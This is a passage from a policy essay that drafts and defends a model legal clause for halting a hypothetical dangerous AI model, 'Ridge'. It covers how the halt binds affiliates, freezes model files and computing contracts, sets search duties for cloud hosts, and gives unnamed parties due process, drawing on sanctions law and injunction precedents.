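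6. *Hosts and resellers.* Within 24 hours of notice, a business that rents out computing power or resells access to AI models must search its customer records for the details in Annex A. It must suspend the machines used by any clear match, preserve the files, and report accounts that show the red flags in Annex C. A site that distributes model files must also search them for the fingerprints in Annex B.
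7. *Evasion.* No one may knowingly help another person avoid this order.
8. *Permitted parties.* Annex D names those who may use or handle Ridge, for what purpose and until when. Permission does not extend to affiliates, and it ends if the permitted party changes owners.
9. *Changes and review.* The regulator may amend the annexes by notice, with written reasons. Anyone affected may request review, and the regulator must answer within two days. A court must hear any challenge within 14 days. This order expires after 60 days unless the regulator renews it on new findings. Annex E states what Tarn Models must show before it may resume.

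### Why the clause covers these companies

Annex A should include the founder as well as the companies. Minxian Kong, whom BIS had not listed, founded Microblox a week after BIS listed E-Science.

Tarn Holdings held 75 percent of Tarn Compute on the reference date, so Tarn Compute stays covered even if Tarn Holdings later cuts its stake to 49 percent, much as property that OFAC has frozen stays frozen after a sale. Kaspersky knew about its proposed ban for eight months, so a fixed 90-day lookback would sometimes be too short. The clause therefore moves the reference date back to the first official warning.

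Binding affiliates this broadly burdens them less than it would under OFAC's rules. A Tarn subsidiary that makes accounting software can keep its bank account, staff and customers. It loses only Ridge and the right to train very large models.

AI bills and laws define control in several ways. California's SB 53, in the text on CounselStack, counts as an affiliate anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" a person and gives no ownership percentage. The Frontier Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another entity, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that controls its subsidiary directly. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball defines control more exactly, to include owning 25 percent of the voting interests or having the right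 to appoint a majority of the governing body.

Ball's test would be easy to apply, but like the British control test, it could spread a halt to a large investor's unrelated AI companies. The model clause avoids this by extending the halt beyond the parties in Annex A only to entities whose AI development those parties direct. However, officials may have to prove that direction from emails and contracts.

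### Why it defines the model this way

A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files give the same code, and almost any change gives a different one. A site that distributes model files can therefore find exact copies of Ridge automatically, without judging what a model can do. Perez notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act already requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies within 48 hours.

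Even another hour of training would change Ridge's fingerprint, so the definition also covers altered versions. Without that wording, Tarn Models could argue that the order doesn't cover a lightly retrained Ridge. A similar argument worked in a dispute over offshore drilling. In 2010, a court blocked the Interior Department's six-month drilling moratorium, and the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. According to Perez, an appeals court found no contempt because the injunction covered only the measure it named.

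US agencies have used broader definitions before. When the Federal Trade Commission found that the photo company Everalbum had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent, it ordered the company to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Perez objects that such orders rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has complied, so the model clause lets the regulator inspect. The sponsor's draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, would also have officials verify a shutdown through audits, usage data or visits.

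### The freeze, the hosts and the annexes

The freeze matters most in the first hours, while officials may still be able to count the copies. It covers computing contracts as well as model files because Tarn Models could otherwise give Skerry a data center reservation that took a year to negotiate. Anyone who buys Ridge despite the freeze, even in good faith, must obey the halt because it applies to everyone with notice. Rusk should therefore make any payment conditional on the regulator's consent.

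Brae has to look for facts that it already records. Annex C adapts some of OFAC's red flags for sham transactions to a cloud account:

- The customer opened or greatly enlarged the account after the reference date.
- It shares a payment account, telephone number, office or senior engineer with an Annex A party.
- It has no plausible business reason for renting so many chips.
- It avoids questions about who directs the work.

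A flag leads to a report, while only a clear match leads to a suspension.

A host must also be able to tell a real notice from a forged one. Perez warns that a system that obeys any plausible request is as easy to hijack as to halt. A competitor could forge an order to take Tarn Models offline, or a criminal could forge one against a hospital. The regulator could publish each notice on its own website, where Brae would check it before acting.

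Annexes let officials add Moss on the day they discover it without rewriting the order. Courts have made similar changes to injunctions. Midpage's *Aevoe Corp. v. Ae Tech Co., Ltd* describes a patent case in which a judge prohibited one company and those acting in concert with it from selling a screen protector, then amended the order to name another seller, S&F. According to Finnegan's *Mere Clarification of Original Injunction Without Modification That Substantially Alters the Legal* (2013), the appeals court treated the changes as clarification, not a substantially new injunction. But Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe the prohibited acts without referring to another document. A judge asked to enforce the halt should therefore copy the relevant annex entries into the injunction.

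Annex D identifies permitted parties by name and job rather than by nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check for its users. The annex could let Tarn's security staff protect the model files and give a hospital 30 days to move its records software to an earlier version of the model.

The review periods come from existing law. A federal judge can issue a restraining order without notifying the other side, but it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. The other side can ask to end it on two days' notice. The 60-day limit matches one in the Clean Air Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue its own emergency order when going to court first is impracticable. Perez recommends that any emergency order to AI infrastructure companies include a short expiry period, written reasons and conditions for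 resuming.

Applied to the five moves, the clause binds Skerry and Tarn Compute as affiliates, and Rusk and Harl as soon as they have notice. Moss violates the clause from the first day because Tarn Models directs its work. Brae may not detect this, since its search will flag Moss only if something links the account to Tarn, such as a senior engineer logging in.

### Overcompliance and hidden owners

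Hosts that fear penalties may cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. After the June 2015 ruling, CloudFlare (2015) told the court that it had closed every account whose web address contained "grooveshark". EFF, a digital rights group that helped CloudFlare challenge the order, pointed out that this affected sites unconnected to the defendants. In July, the judge ruled that CloudFlare did not have to search for violators and had to act only when it knew of one, for example after the record companies notified it. The final order, which Techdirt's *Court Says RIAA Can Just Tell Cloudflare Any Site Is A Grooveshark* (2015) quotes and criticizes, gave CloudFlare 48 hours to act after such notice.

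The model clause requires more of Brae than the July ruling required of CloudFlare, because Brae has to search. But it only has to search once per notice, for the listed details, and it does not have to read customers' data. Only the regulator can send a notice, whereas the record companies could send their own to CloudFlare. A statute should also protect a host that follows the clause in good faith from lawsuits by its customers.

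Brae might still overcomply by closing every flagged account to avoid the paperwork. Congress could forbid it to close accounts before the regulator answers, but then Moss would keep training until the answer came. A one-day deadline for the regulator's answer would limit the harm with or without that ban.

The duty should also extend no further than companies that supply computing power or access to the model. EFF (2022) objected in a court brief to an injunction that purported to bind hundreds or perhaps thousands of outside businesses, including internet service providers. If the halt covered every company that carried Ridge's data, a telephone company would have to inspect traffic it could not read.

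Hidden ownership causes less trouble here than in the Affiliates Rule, because the clause requires Tarn Holdings, not Brae, to identify Tarn's affiliates. An owner who lies in that report commits a separate violation, which may be easier to prove than control of an affiliate. But Brae will miss a front company whose owner appears in no record. A rule like BIS's Red Flag 29 would not help, because it makes exporters resolve doubts about a known owner. Checking the ownership of large customers at sign-up would catch some of these fronts.

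### Companies the order does not name

Skerry, Rusk and Harl could all complain that officials stopped their business without hearing them. In *Regal Knitwear*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts may not punish people who act independently and "whose rights have not been adjudged according to law". In a 1993 decision (Justia, 1993), an appeals court accepted a temporary order prohibiting certain conduct by Little, an unnamed party acting in concert with the defendant, but set aside the permanent version in a dispute over notice.

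The model clause follows the same pattern. A company the order does not name has to stop when it receives notice, and it can be penalized only for what it does afterward. It gets an answer from the regulator within two days and a court hearing within two weeks. At that hearing, officials should have to prove that the company is an affiliate or has a copy of Ridge, since the company may be unable to prove that it is not a front for someone else.

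This is fairer to Skerry than to Harl. Skerry exists to keep Ridge running, while Harl paid for a license and may go bankrupt during a halt it did nothing to cause. If Ridge is dangerous, Harl's copy is dangerous too, so an exemption makes little sense. Congress could instead let honest license holders recover their losses from Tarn Models, or from the government if a court finds the halt unjustified.

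Chief Justice Stone's worry about frightened buyers applies only partly, because the clause should deter people from buying Ridge. Buyers of Tarn's other assets take on no duties, so that the clause does not deter them from buying, for example, its accounting software.

### Hosts abroad

If Tarn Models sent a copy of Ridge to a host in a country that ignored American orders, the clause could not stop the host from running it. The clause would still bind US persons who worked for the host, sold it machines or offered its service to Americans, provided they knew that the host was helping to keep Ridge available. The record companies used a similar approach when they turned from a Swiss registrar to CloudFlare.

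Such pressure would be weaker against a host that already had its chips and served only local customers. Such a host could run Ridge on a few servers for years. Other governments might help, but voluntary cooperation has limits. Perez describes the group of companies and internet organizations that fought the Conficker computer worm from 2008, which one participant said "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The clause therefore depends on export controls and on freezing Ridge before a copy leaves the country.

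### What Congress would have to add

Officials can already use export licenses, OFAC freezes and injunctions to do some of what the clause would do. But an injunction needs a legal ground, and no federal statute makes it unlawful to run an AI model just because officials consider it dangerous.

Congress would have to supply five things:

- the power to halt a model inside the United States, with a stated test for using it
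- a duty on everyone with notice and a copy, whatever their revenue or relationship to the developer
- the power to freeze model files and computing contracts, and to bind affiliates as of an earlier date
- the search duty for hosts, with protection from lawsuits
- a named court with fixed deadlines, and a rule on who pays for a mistaken halt

Congress could do much of this by amending the AI Kill Switch Act so that an order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone with notice who holds a copy of the model. The regulator could then handle the annexes, red flags and permitted parties by rule, without returning to Congress for each new case like Moss.
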